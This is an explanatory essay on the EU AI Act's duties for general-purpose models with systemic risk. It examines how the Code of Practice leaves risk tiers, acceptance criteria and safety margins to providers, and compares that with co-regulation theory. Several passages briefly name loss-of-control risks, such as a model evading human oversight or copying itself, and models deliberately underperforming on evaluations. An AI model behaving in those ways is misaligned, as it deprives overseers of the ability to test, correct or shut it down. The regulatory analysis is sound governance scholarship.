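# Who sets the systemic-risk thresholds under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

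## The AI Act's duties for the most capable models, and why a code was needed

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that sorts job applications. Chapter V covers the models these products run on, and a few of its articles apply only to the most capable ones. The companies that provide those models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which the Act defines.

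The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way of meeting these duties. A company that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter decides how much systemic risk is too much, since neither the Act nor the Code fixes a level. It writes its own risk thresholds, justifies them, and reports to the Commission on how it applied them.

### Which models carry systemic risk

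Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products (consolidated text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The definition applies whether the company sells access to the model or gives it away. It excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

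The definition contains no number, but Commission guidelines supply a rough one. According to an overview of the Code by policy researchers Farrell and Emborg (2025), the guidelines look for a model that was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part, and the total over a training run is the usual measure of how much computing went into a model.

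A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies wherever the provider is based, but one outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. A company that modifies another company's model can also become a provider. Under its guidelines, the Commission presumes that it does when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original.

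The AI Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than the phrase suggests. The risk has to be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It has to have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It also has to be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model. Read literally, this definition shifts as the most advanced models improve, and it excludes any danger that a middling model also poses, however serious.

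Capability is hard to measure, so the Act uses computing power instead. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if it took more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations) to train. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission once the model crosses that threshold, or once it becomes known that it will. The provider can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

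The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as having systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. It has written that the degree of autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The 10^25 threshold determines which providers have the extra duties. Providers set separate thresholds under the Code for how dangerous a model may be before they have to hold it back.

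### Four duties, none with a limit

Article 55(1) adds four duties to the ones that every provider of a general-purpose model has.

| Point | What the provider must do | Words that set a standard |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and document the tests | "reflecting the state of the art" |
| (b) | Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources | none |
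| (c) | Track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures | "without undue delay" |
| (d) | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack | "an adequate level" |

Point (b) is the one that needs a limit, but it sets no standard for how far a provider must reduce a risk. "Mitigate" could mean reducing a risk slightly or almost eliminating it. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, without giving a value for either. Article 56 adds that measures in a code must be proportionate to the risks. This is a reason to do more about a large risk than a small one, but it does not define when a provider has done enough.

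The Act's closest equivalent to a list of intolerable outcomes is its definition of a serious incident: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. But under point (c), providers must report these events after they happen. Neither the definition nor point (c) specifies what probability of such an event is tolerable when a model is released.

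### Why a code, when a standard is the usual tool

EU product law normally leaves this kind of detail to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. But CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that do most of this work, often need up to three years to write a standard, and longer for technical subjects, according to Farrell and Emborg. In August 2025 the Commission had not yet drafted its request for a standard on general-purpose models, and Farrell and Emborg expected no standard before August 2027.

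The duties, however, applied from 2 August 2025. Providers would have had to mitigate systemic risk for at least two years without an agreed text on how to do it. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill this gap. The AI Office can invite providers to help draw up a code, with support from civil society and academics, and providers can then rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a standard exists.

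The Act also allowed the Commission to issue common rules for Articles 53 and 55 itself if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. In principle, those rules could have included the Commission's own risk limits. The Commission did not use this power, because the Code arrived three weeks before the cut-off (though ten weeks after its own deadline of 2 May) and the Commission and the member states' representatives judged it adequate. Provider-set thresholds were therefore a choice made in drafting the Code, not a requirement of the Act.

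### The bodies involved and the three chapters

Besides the providers, four groups have a role. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and its acts are legally the Commission's. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Office had 145 staff in July 2026, 38 of them on its AI safety team. The AI Board is made up of member-state representatives and advises the Commission on the Act.

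The Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, can formally alert the European Commission that a model deserves designation. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) appeared in August. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs drafted the Code. Nine of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the technology-policy specialist Marietje Schaake, were responsible for the chapter on systemic risk.

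The Code has three chapters and twelve commitments. The Transparency and Copyright chapters contain one commitment each, and both apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. Under the Transparency chapter, providers commit to keep documentation of each model in a standard form and supply it to the AI Office and to companies that build on the model. Under the Copyright chapter, they commit to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, for instance by having their crawlers obey websites' machine-readable instructions not to copy content.

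The other ten commitments make up the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Its central requirement is that each provider write a framework setting out how it will keep systemic risks "acceptable", including the risk tiers it will use to judge its models. A company that declines to sign the code, as Meta has, must still fulfil all four duties in Article 55 and show by other adequate means that it does so.

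### When the rules apply

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of general-purpose model providers begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, begin to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

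In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The package delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. It did not delay the powers over general-purpose models. Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Article 113 still gives 2 August 2026 as the general date of application.

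The AI Office used the powers within the month. On 24 August it sent providers its first formal requests for information and added questions on Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The 2027 deadline applies to advanced models as well as outdated ones. When the Code came out, its chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as typical of the models their chapter was for. All three were already on the market, so their providers have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

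### How many providers are in scope

The chairs drafted the Safety and Security chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it. They explained this in a statement that accompanied the Code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces. They also warned that, on some estimates, hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. (The range counts providers and the warning counts models, and one provider can easily have ten models.)

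For mid-2025 the assumption looks right. Farrell and Emborg cite an estimate of 11 providers worldwide above the threshold. The research group Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Judging by the models' names, they come from twelve developers, some of which may not sell in the EU. Epoch could not rule out another 22 models. These figures are rough. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch infers training compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and about a third of the 33 models are within that factor of the threshold.

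There is no good count of models with systemic risk, or of their providers, for late 2026. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, but no public list seems to exist yet. A European Commission question-and-answer page says that "most of the relevant providers" have signed the Code, but doesn't give the total. The Code's list of signatories can't fill the gap, because many of the 25 companies on it in August 2025 were small firms with no model near the frontier.

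The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, counted the training-data summaries that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the group found 39 and believed 20 more models should have had one. Models with systemic risk are a subset of general-purpose models, so if the search was anywhere near complete, the newly released ones number in the dozens at most, not the hundreds.

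The chairs' assumption of 5 to 15 providers is now doubtful at the top end. AIAL found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, and named seven others with recent models, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Nobody has shown publicly which of the seven exceed 10^25 FLOP and also place their models on the EU market, but five more providers would be enough to raise the 2025 estimate of 11 above 15.

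Part of the problem is that the compute threshold is fixed while the most advanced models are trained with more and more compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and that Grok-3, from early 2025, took 46 times the threshold. GPT-4 is now far behind the most advanced models, but the presumption would still cover it. The Commission can raise the threshold by delegated act, and the chairs urged it to do so or to find a quicker way for providers to contest the presumption. Epoch AI concluded much the same in a separate analysis, saying that regulators who rely on training compute must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. The Omnibus left the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

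The count is relevant to who should set risk thresholds. Letting providers set them makes most sense if each provider knows its model better than any outsider and employs people who can turn that knowledge into measurable tiers. OpenAI and Google fit that description, but a company that passes 10^25 FLOP in 2027 because computing has become cheap may not. The chapter's recitals allow simplified compliance for smaller companies, such as exemptions from some reporting, which would leave the AI Office with less information about the thresholds it has most reason to check.

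## What co-regulation means, and how far the Code fits the definition

Co-regulation usually means that the law sets a goal and private parties help work out the details. The term fits only part of the Code. Appointed experts wrote the text that all signatories share, and public bodies assessed it. Each provider then writes its own risk thresholds, and nobody approves those in advance.

### The 2003 definition

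The European Parliament, Council and Commission defined co-regulation in their 2003 *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making*. This was their first common definition, according to *Better lawmaking Information Note 2*. Point 18 describes co-regulation as a mechanism by which a legislative act "entrusts the attainment of the objectives defined by the legislative authority" to parties recognised in the field, such as companies, employers and unions, non-governmental organisations or associations.

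Under co-regulation, the legislature first set the objective. The private parties could then conclude voluntary agreements on the practical arrangements. The Commission checked that a draft agreement complied with the law and forwarded it to Parliament and the Council. The underlying law could give those two institutions two months to suggest changes or object, and it had to provide for a party breaking the agreement or the agreement failing. According to the European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement*, a parliamentary committee went further and said that Parliament should refuse any co-regulation law without explicit provisions for verification and for calling the matter back to the legislature.

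The European Parliament, Council and Commission also agreed, in point 17, not to use co-regulation "where fundamental rights or important political options are at stake" or where rules must apply uniformly in all member states. Read strictly, this would probably have ruled out letting providers set the thresholds for systemic risk. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights, and how much risk of a mass-casualty attack the public should bear is an important political question. A defender could reply that Parliament and the Council made the political choice themselves when they adopted the Act, and left others only to carry it out. That reply works for most of the Code but works badly for the thresholds, because the Act doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

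### What became of the definition

The 2003 limits no longer apply because a new agreement replaced the old one in 2016. Verbruggen points out in *Private Regulation in EU Better Regulation* (2017) that the new agreement neither defines nor mentions co-regulation.

The institutions had made little use of the concept in the meantime. Verbruggen, a legal scholar, cites a study which found that Commission departments considered co-regulation in six of their first 70 impact assessments, completed between 2003 and 2005. The share rose to about a fifth by 2008, though these figures don't show how often the departments chose co-regulation. The Commission had promised to use it in environmental policy, but by 2008 the EU had adopted no agreements of the promised kind.

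Verbruggen partly blames the definitions, calling them too rigid for what regulators and companies actually did. The advertising industry is his main example. In the early 1990s the Commission worried that different national advertising codes would obstruct the single market, and the industry faced EU legislation if it did not coordinate them. In 1992 the industry set up a European alliance to coordinate the codes, and the Commission later backed the alliance. This was formally self-regulation, but the industry acted under threat and with official support. The Commission's power to issue common rules if the AI Code failed was a similar threat.

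The European Commission's *Better Regulation Toolbox* (2023), a manual for its officials, still defines co-regulation. Its definition is close to the 2003 wording but looser. The objectives may come from "other policy documents" as well as legislation, and the list of parties now includes standardisation bodies. The exclusion for fundamental rights and political choices has also been dropped, and under the Toolbox officials cannot rule out co-regulation in advance for any policy area. But the Toolbox is only guidance, and the EU currently has no binding definition of co-regulation. Calling the Code co-regulation therefore describes how it works and has no legal consequences.

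### Self-regulation, direct rules and standards

The 2003 agreement defines self-regulation as companies or other private groups adopting common guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves". It gives codes of practice as a typical example, but the Code's name is not good evidence that it is self-regulation. According to the Toolbox, the industry starts the process and is responsible for enforcement, but this pure form is uncommon because the Commission usually prompts or helps to organise the process.

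One of the Toolbox's examples is a set of voluntary agreements in which European, Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reduce the carbon dioxide emissions of new cars. By 2007 the industry had made progress towards a target of 140 grams per kilometre. But the Commission concluded that the EU would miss its own objective of 120 grams by 2012 without further measures, and it announced legislation for a mandatory limit of 130 grams. It could tell because everyone was measuring the same thing against public targets. If each carmaker had defined its own unit and limit, the shortfall would have been much harder to see.

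With direct regulation, the state writes the rule itself, as the EU legislature did with the AI Act's compute threshold.

The Toolbox counts legislation that relies on harmonised standards as co-regulation, although these standards look like a separate category. Verbruggen reports a suggestion that the 2003 definition was modelled on harmonised standards. Since the 1980s, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to private standards bodies. These bodies work by consensus, and following one of their standards has a stronger effect in law than signing the Code.

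A standard would not necessarily have set a common risk limit either. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a standard for high-risk AI systems that covers accuracy and provides metrics and guidance on method, but sets no minimum accuracy for putting a system on the market. So the choice of a code over a standard can't fully explain why providers set their own thresholds.

### When the company writes the rule

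Two ideas from regulatory theory are more useful for the thresholds, because both deal with individual companies. The first is enforced self-regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The state requires each company to write rules for its own operations, and the regulator approves them or sends them back if they are too lax. The company's compliance staff do most of the monitoring, and the regulator checks on the staff. Breaking approved rules is an offence, just as if the state had written them.

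Ayres and Braithwaite use "co-regulation" only for schemes in which an industry association writes the rules and government oversees or ratifies them. Under their own proposal, companies write their own rules and regulators approve them. They recognised that companies might write rules that help them evade the spirit of the law, and that regulators would have a huge number of rulebooks to approve. The workload is a much smaller problem for advanced AI, which has so few providers. A shortage of people who can judge the rulebooks may be a bigger one, given the size of the AI Office's safety team.

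Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described the other idea in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They divide a company's activity into planning, acting and producing results. A regulator can prescribe the action, such as fitting a particular filter to a chimney, or the result, such as a maximum level of pollution. It can also require the company to plan by identifying its hazards, choosing measures against them, monitoring whether these work and keeping records. This last approach is management-based regulation, and the regulator does not have to approve the plan beforehand.

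Food safety is one of their cases. Under US rules, a meat plant has to find the points in its process where contamination could occur and set a "critical limit" for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. The plant sets these limits itself, much as an AI provider sets its risk tiers, but they must be strict enough to meet any performance standard the Department of Agriculture has issued. The Code has no equivalent of that public minimum.

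Coglianese and Lazer expect planning requirements to make most sense when companies differ a lot from one another and results are hard to measure. Results are clearly hard to measure for AI providers, because catastrophic misuse is rare and a regulator can't wait to count cases. It is less clear that the providers differ a lot, since there are few of them and they build their models in broadly similar ways. If anything, this is a reason to try common thresholds.

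### Three earlier EU arrangements

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets industry associations write codes of conduct. The Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018 as promises by online platforms and advertisers. The signatories strengthened it in 2022, and in July 2025 it became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The table compares GDPR codes, the disinformation code and harmonised product standards with the two parts of the AI Code.

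| Arrangement | Who writes it | Who approves it | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR codes of conduct | Industry associations | A national data protection authority | Monitoring bodies, with the authorities behind them |
| Disinformation code, 2018 and 2022 | The signatories, with Commission guidance in 2022 | Nobody formally | Nobody; the Commission followed the signatories' reports |
| Disinformation code under the DSA | The signatories (the 2022 text) | The Commission and a board of national regulators | The Commission, through the DSA's own duties and yearly audits |
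| Harmonised product standards | European standards bodies | The Commission, by publishing a reference | National market authorities, under the product law |
| AI Code, shared text | Thirteen appointed experts | The AI Office and the AI Board, by an adequacy assessment | The Commission, through the AI Act's duties |
| AI Code, a provider's thresholds | The provider | Nobody in advance | The Commission, through the AI Act's duties |

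*The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis written in March 2025 while the Code was still a draft, calls the GDPR codes perhaps the Code's closest precedent. Both link voluntary commitments to a binding law and help companies show that they comply. The comparison holds for the shared text, except that industry did not write it. It does not hold for the thresholds, because a privacy regulator sees the substance of a GDPR code before approving it, whereas the AI Office and the AI Board approved a text that left providers to set the thresholds later.

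The disinformation code has the most instructive record. In 2018, before the code took effect, a sounding board of media, civil society and academic representatives objected that it had no measurable objectives or means of enforcement, and refused to call it even self-regulation. In its September 2020 assessment, the Commission found that platforms applied the code inconsistently and incompletely across services and countries, that they lacked uniform definitions, and that the commitments had gaps. It attributed some of these problems to the code's self-regulatory nature. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2021 that the code had fallen short of its goal to hold platforms accountable.

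The 2022 version contained far more detailed commitments and required reporting against indicators, partly to fix these faults. Companies could still leave, however, as Twitter did in 2023. Bringing the code under the DSA linked it to a law with fines, although joining is still voluntary.

The AI Code avoids the worst of this history because the law behind it binds even providers that refuse to sign. But platforms were hard to compare in 2020 because there were no uniform definitions, and that problem could easily recur. Two providers can both comply with the AI Code while using tiers that measure different capabilities and stop at different levels of danger.

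### The shared text as co-regulation

The Code's shared text fits the Toolbox definition of co-regulation fairly well. Article 56 of the Act provides for it, the Act sets the duties it is meant to fulfil, and a public body had to find it adequate.

The Code still departs from the 2003 model, under which the affected parties reach an agreement among themselves. The AI Office picked independent chairs to draft the Code, and they could adopt a rule that most participants disliked. Providers took part in the drafting, but their formal decision came afterwards, when they chose whether to sign. No earlier EU code seems to have handed the drafting to outside experts in quite this way. Drafting the shared text was therefore more like public rule-making than drafting a GDPR code is.

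The legislature's position is weaker than it was under the 2003 model. The chairs consulted members of the European Parliament on each draft, but Article 56 gives Parliament no formal role. It contains nothing like the two-month period for objections or the call-back mechanism that a committee insisted on in 2003.

### The thresholds as management-based regulation

For the thresholds, by contrast, the Code prescribes a process for setting and applying them but leaves their content to the provider. This is regulation at the planning stage, in Coglianese and Lazer's sense. A signatory would plainly fail to meet its commitments if it wrote no framework, but it might still meet them with a lenient one.

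The Code's approach to thresholds leaves more to companies than the usual examples of management-based regulation do. A meat plant chooses how to control contamination, but the government can still set a contamination limit and test the meat. An AI provider chooses its methods and also decides how much risk is too much. The public contribution is limited to general terms such as "acceptable" and the AI Office's later interpretation of them.

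Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose nearly the reverse. Governments would set the required outcomes, and companies would have to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, which would compete to find the best methods. Under this division of labour, government should keep the job of setting the risk limit. They argue that government lacks the technical ability to write detailed AI rules, but that leaving standards to industry gives value judgements to the wrong people. They write that their model goes further towards effective regulation than enforced self-regulation or management-based regulation. Clark works at Anthropic, which has signed the Code and sets thresholds under it.

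### The case for other labels

*Regulating AI Agents* discusses the whole Code under the heading of self-regulation, on the grounds that industry did much to shape it and that it leaves providers considerable discretion. The history gives this some support, since the idea of codes apparently came from a November 2023 paper by the French, German and Italian governments that called for "mandatory self-regulation". But the label is unconvincing for the shared text, because industry did not start the process or write the text, and does not enforce it. The label fits the thresholds better, though still imperfectly, because under the 2003 definition companies adopt *common* guidelines, and the providers have no common threshold.

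The entire arrangement, including the thresholds, could also be called co-regulation if the term requires only that the law set the objective and public oversight while private parties help write or apply the detailed rules. This use of the term isn't wrong, but it gives the same name to the Code's text, which public bodies examined, and the disputed thresholds, which only the company has agreed to.

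Enforced self-regulation is the most serious alternative to co-regulation as a description of how the thresholds are set. The company writes the rule, as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, and the only part of their model missing is the regulator's approval of that rule. Signatories also commit to implementing their frameworks, and the Commission has announced that it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments. A provider that ignored its own threshold could therefore face enforcement, even though the Act contains no such threshold.

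Ayres and Braithwaite relied on that approval to stop companies from writing self-serving rules, so its absence is a good reason to prefer the management-based label for now. The AI Office could change this without an amendment to the Act. If it began reviewing frameworks as they arrived, objecting to weak tiers and getting providers to rewrite them, it would be approving thresholds in practice. It has had the powers to insist on such changes only since August 2026.

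## What a provider must define, justify and decide

Measure 4.1 of the Code, a few paragraphs on deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable, mainly determines how lenient a signatory's framework can be. (Numbered measures spell out each of the chapter's ten commitments.) Measure 4.1 covers the third step of a four-step procedure, in which a provider identifies its model's systemic risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, and then either goes ahead or adds safeguards and starts again.

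The provider must complete this procedure before it places a model on the EU market, and repeat it if something later undermines the result, such as a serious incident or a jump in what the model can do. In between, it runs lighter tests at "trigger points" it chooses, for instance after a certain amount of training.

### Identifying and estimating the risks

Commitment 2 requires every signatory to assess four specified risks. The first two are that a model could help someone build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or carry out large cyberattacks. The third is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model. The fourth is harmful manipulation, where the model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

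The provider must also look for other systemic risks. It lists possible risks under the five kinds of harm named in the Act's definition. The examples in Appendix 1 range from major accidents to concentration of power and non-consensual intimate images. The provider must take account of relevant information from the AI Office and the Scientific Panel, so these public bodies can draw its attention to a risk. It then decides, partly by judgement, which risks meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. It doesn't have to define thresholds for the risks it excludes, but it can't exclude the four specified risks.

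Commitment 3 covers analysis. The provider collects background information from sources such as research, incident databases and interviews. It tests the model, works out how the model could lead to harm, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm.

Appendix 3 sets detailed rules for the tests. Testers must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also take part, unless the provider searches early and finds nobody qualified, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

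The rules for the estimate are much looser. A provider must use state-of-the-art methods, but it can choose how to express the result. The Code's examples include both a range of probabilities set against a range of damage in euros and a single word such as "moderate".

### What counts as a tier

Measure 4.1 covers how providers judge the risks they have estimated. For each risk, the provider defines systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk set in advance. The tiers must be measurable, be defined in terms of what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached.

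Defining tiers by capability is practical because, before release, a provider can test what a model can do but can't observe any harm that follows release. Providers may add other measures, such as risk estimates or the model's propensities (how it tends to behave), but can't rely on these alone. A tier defined only as "a 1% yearly chance of a major attack" would not qualify, because it includes no capability.

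The Code doesn't define "measurable", and common tests don't help much with some of the specified risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public tests according to the Code's list of capabilities and propensities. On average, about 93% of the relevant questions concerned two propensities: making things up and performing unreliably. None tested a model's ability to evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own, all of which are central to loss of control.

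The choice of tests explains part of this result. All six are sets of questions with known answers, which wouldn't be expected to show whether a model can copy itself to another server. A provider can't base a loss-of-control tier on tests like these and has to build or commission its own, so it will often choose both the test and the score that defines the tier.

Each scale must include a tier that the model has not reached, so if a new model reaches the top tier, the provider has to define a higher one. But the provider doesn't have to treat the risk at that higher tier as unacceptable. An earlier draft required each scale to include at least one tier at which the risk was unacceptable, and *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) still quotes that wording as current. A news summary from the legal publisher Lexis+, written before the May 2025 deadline, also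 describes a draft that separated acceptable from unacceptable tiers. The final text apparently lets a provider attach safeguards to every tier without naming any capability that it would refuse to release regardless of safeguards.

A provider must use tiers for the four specified risks. For any other systemic risk, it may use different acceptance criteria if tiers are not suitable. The Code does not explain this difference, but its lists suggest a reason. Each specified risk corresponds to abilities listed in Appendix 1, such as offensive hacking or deception, and more ability generally means more danger. Harm to privacy or public mental health depends more on how many people use a model and what they use it for, so tiers based on capabilities would measure it poorly.

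Harmful manipulation fits this reasoning less well than the other three. A mildly persuasive model with half a billion users could do more to distort an election than a very persuasive one with a few thousand. The Code still requires capability tiers for it, although a provider may add the number of users as a further measure.

### Tiers, acceptance criteria and mitigation triggers

The level a model has reached is different from the rule for deciding whether its risk is acceptable and from the safeguards required at that level, though the three are easy to confuse. The examples in this table are invented.

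| Term | What it is | Example for cyber offence |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | A level of capability that stands for a level of risk | The model solves 60% of a set of expert hacking tasks |
| Acceptance criterion | A rule for deciding whether the risk is acceptable | A model in this tier is acceptable if professional testers can't get past its safeguards in 200 hours |
| Mitigation trigger | What the provider must do once a model reaches the tier | Only vetted users get full access |

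The Code's vocabulary adds to the confusion. Its glossary lists tiers as one kind of acceptance criteria but has no term for a mitigation trigger, even though every framework must describe in general terms which safeguards are needed at each tier. The Code's "trigger points" only determine when a provider runs its lighter tests, not when it must add safeguards. Kyrychenko and colleagues mistake them for amounts of computing that bring extra legal duties.

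A provider can't tell from a tier alone whether a model's risk is acceptable. Suppose a model is good enough at hacking to reach a tier, and the provider adds a filter that blocks hacking requests. The filter may reduce the risk a lot, but the model stays in the same tier because its underlying capabilities haven't changed. The provider needs a criterion that takes the filter into account before it can call the risk acceptable. A framework with strict tiers can therefore still be lenient if its standards for safeguards are too low.

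### The safety margin

A provider must include a safety margin when it applies its criteria. The margin has to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, for example because users connect it to better tools. It also has to allow for tests that understated the model's abilities (under-elicitation) and for safeguards that someone gets round or switches off. The Code also mentions the past accuracy of similar assessments, so a provider that has repeatedly underestimated its models should presumably use a wider margin.

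The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the Code sets no minimum size and no method for combining the different allowances. The provider has to give details of the margin in its Model Report, the document it sends to the AI Office for each model. The AI Office can use the report to check whether the provider has considered each source of error, but it has no figure in the Code to check the margin's size against.

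### Justifying the tiers and forecasting the next one

A provider must set out its tiers and criteria in its framework and explain how it will use them. It must also justify how their use "ensures" that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, so merely describing its procedure would not be enough. The overall risk needs a separate judgement because a model could fall just within the limits on cyber offence, CBRN and manipulation and still be too dangerous in total. The Code gives no method for adding up such different risks.

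In the Model Report, the provider applies this reasoning to a particular model, explaining in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and naming the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) considers it critical that providers define their tiers in advance. Before the Code, AI companies had almost never defined how much risk was acceptable, so they could decide at release, when they had most to gain from accepting more risk. CSET accepts that providers still choose the level under the Code, but argues that they can no longer adjust it to suit a particular release.

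A provider may well know how its model performed before it has to settle its thresholds, because it can finalise its framework as late as two weeks before release. It can also change a threshold afterwards by revising the framework, but it must record what it changed and why, and show the AI Office the change.

For every risk with tiers, the framework must also include the provider's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The provider can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on joint estimates with other providers, but it has to state its assumptions and uncertainties. These forecasts could give the AI Office useful warning, but how useful depends on the spacing of the tiers. A provider whose next tier is far above the current one can honestly forecast that no model will reach it for years, even while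 its models become much more dangerous.

### Going ahead or reassessing

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. The rule therefore also applies inside the company, before any customer has access.

If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the provider must act before it proceeds. It can withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, and it adds safeguards. The Code's examples of safeguards include removing dangerous material from the training data, monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse, and giving access to vetted users first. The provider then identifies and analyses the risks again and decides whether they are now acceptable. The Code doesn't limit how many times the provider may repeat this process, and it specifies no level of capability at which the provider must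 stop trying.

Governments have no fixed role in the decision. A provider must state in its framework whether input from outside bodies, including governments, influences the decision. It can comply by stating that there is no such input.

### Using an earlier model as the yardstick

Appendix 2 allows a simpler procedure for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, which the Code calls a safe reference model. The provider compares the two models separately for each risk. The new model must not create any materially different scenario of harm. It must score no higher than the earlier model on short tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. The provider must also know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

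If a model passes for a given risk, the provider doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If it passes for every risk, the provider can also skip the routine six-monthly updates to its Model Report. These exemptions are sensible for minor releases, since a model no more capable than one already in wide use probably adds little danger.

The choice of reference model is more questionable. A model can qualify by having gone through the full procedure, with a Model Report at the AI Office. It can also qualify if it was on the market before the Code came out, as long as the provider knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This second route doesn't require anyone to have applied a tier or an acceptance criterion to the model. In effect, the risks of models on the market in mid-2025 count as acceptable unless there is evidence that they aren't.

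A lenient decision can also affect later models, because the provider can use a model accepted under loose tiers as the reference for the next one. The Code partly guards against this by removing a model's reference status if reasonable grounds emerge for believing its risks are unacceptable. The provider then has six months to find another reference or do the work it had skipped.

### "Appropriate", "state of the art" and "acceptable"

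The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code defines "appropriate" and "state of the art" but not "acceptable" or "safety margin".

A measure is "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The tiers are meant to ensure that risks are acceptable, but the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable by applying its own criteria, which include the tiers. Read this way, the definitions are circular. The duty to justify the tiers makes sense only if "acceptable" means something more than "passes the provider's own criteria", since otherwise any set of tiers would be justified. The Code doesn't define what more it means.

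"State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. "Best practice" means what providers accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Providers therefore set the baseline collectively, and each must exceed it.

This works reasonably well for methods. A provider that used an outdated test when better ones were available would fall short, unless it could conclusively rule out the risk with the simpler test. But while a better test measures more accurately how dangerous a model is, it can't determine how much danger is tolerable. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, these terms generally leave providers to choose and justify the measures they consider appropriate or state of the art, which "invites divergent interpretations and complicates enforcement".

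The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) illustrates how a lawyer might interpret "acceptable", although it deals with a different commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. It interprets that commitment using the ordinary meaning of its words, the surrounding text, its purpose, and general principles of EU law such as proportionality and *effet utile* (the idea that a rule should have practical effect).

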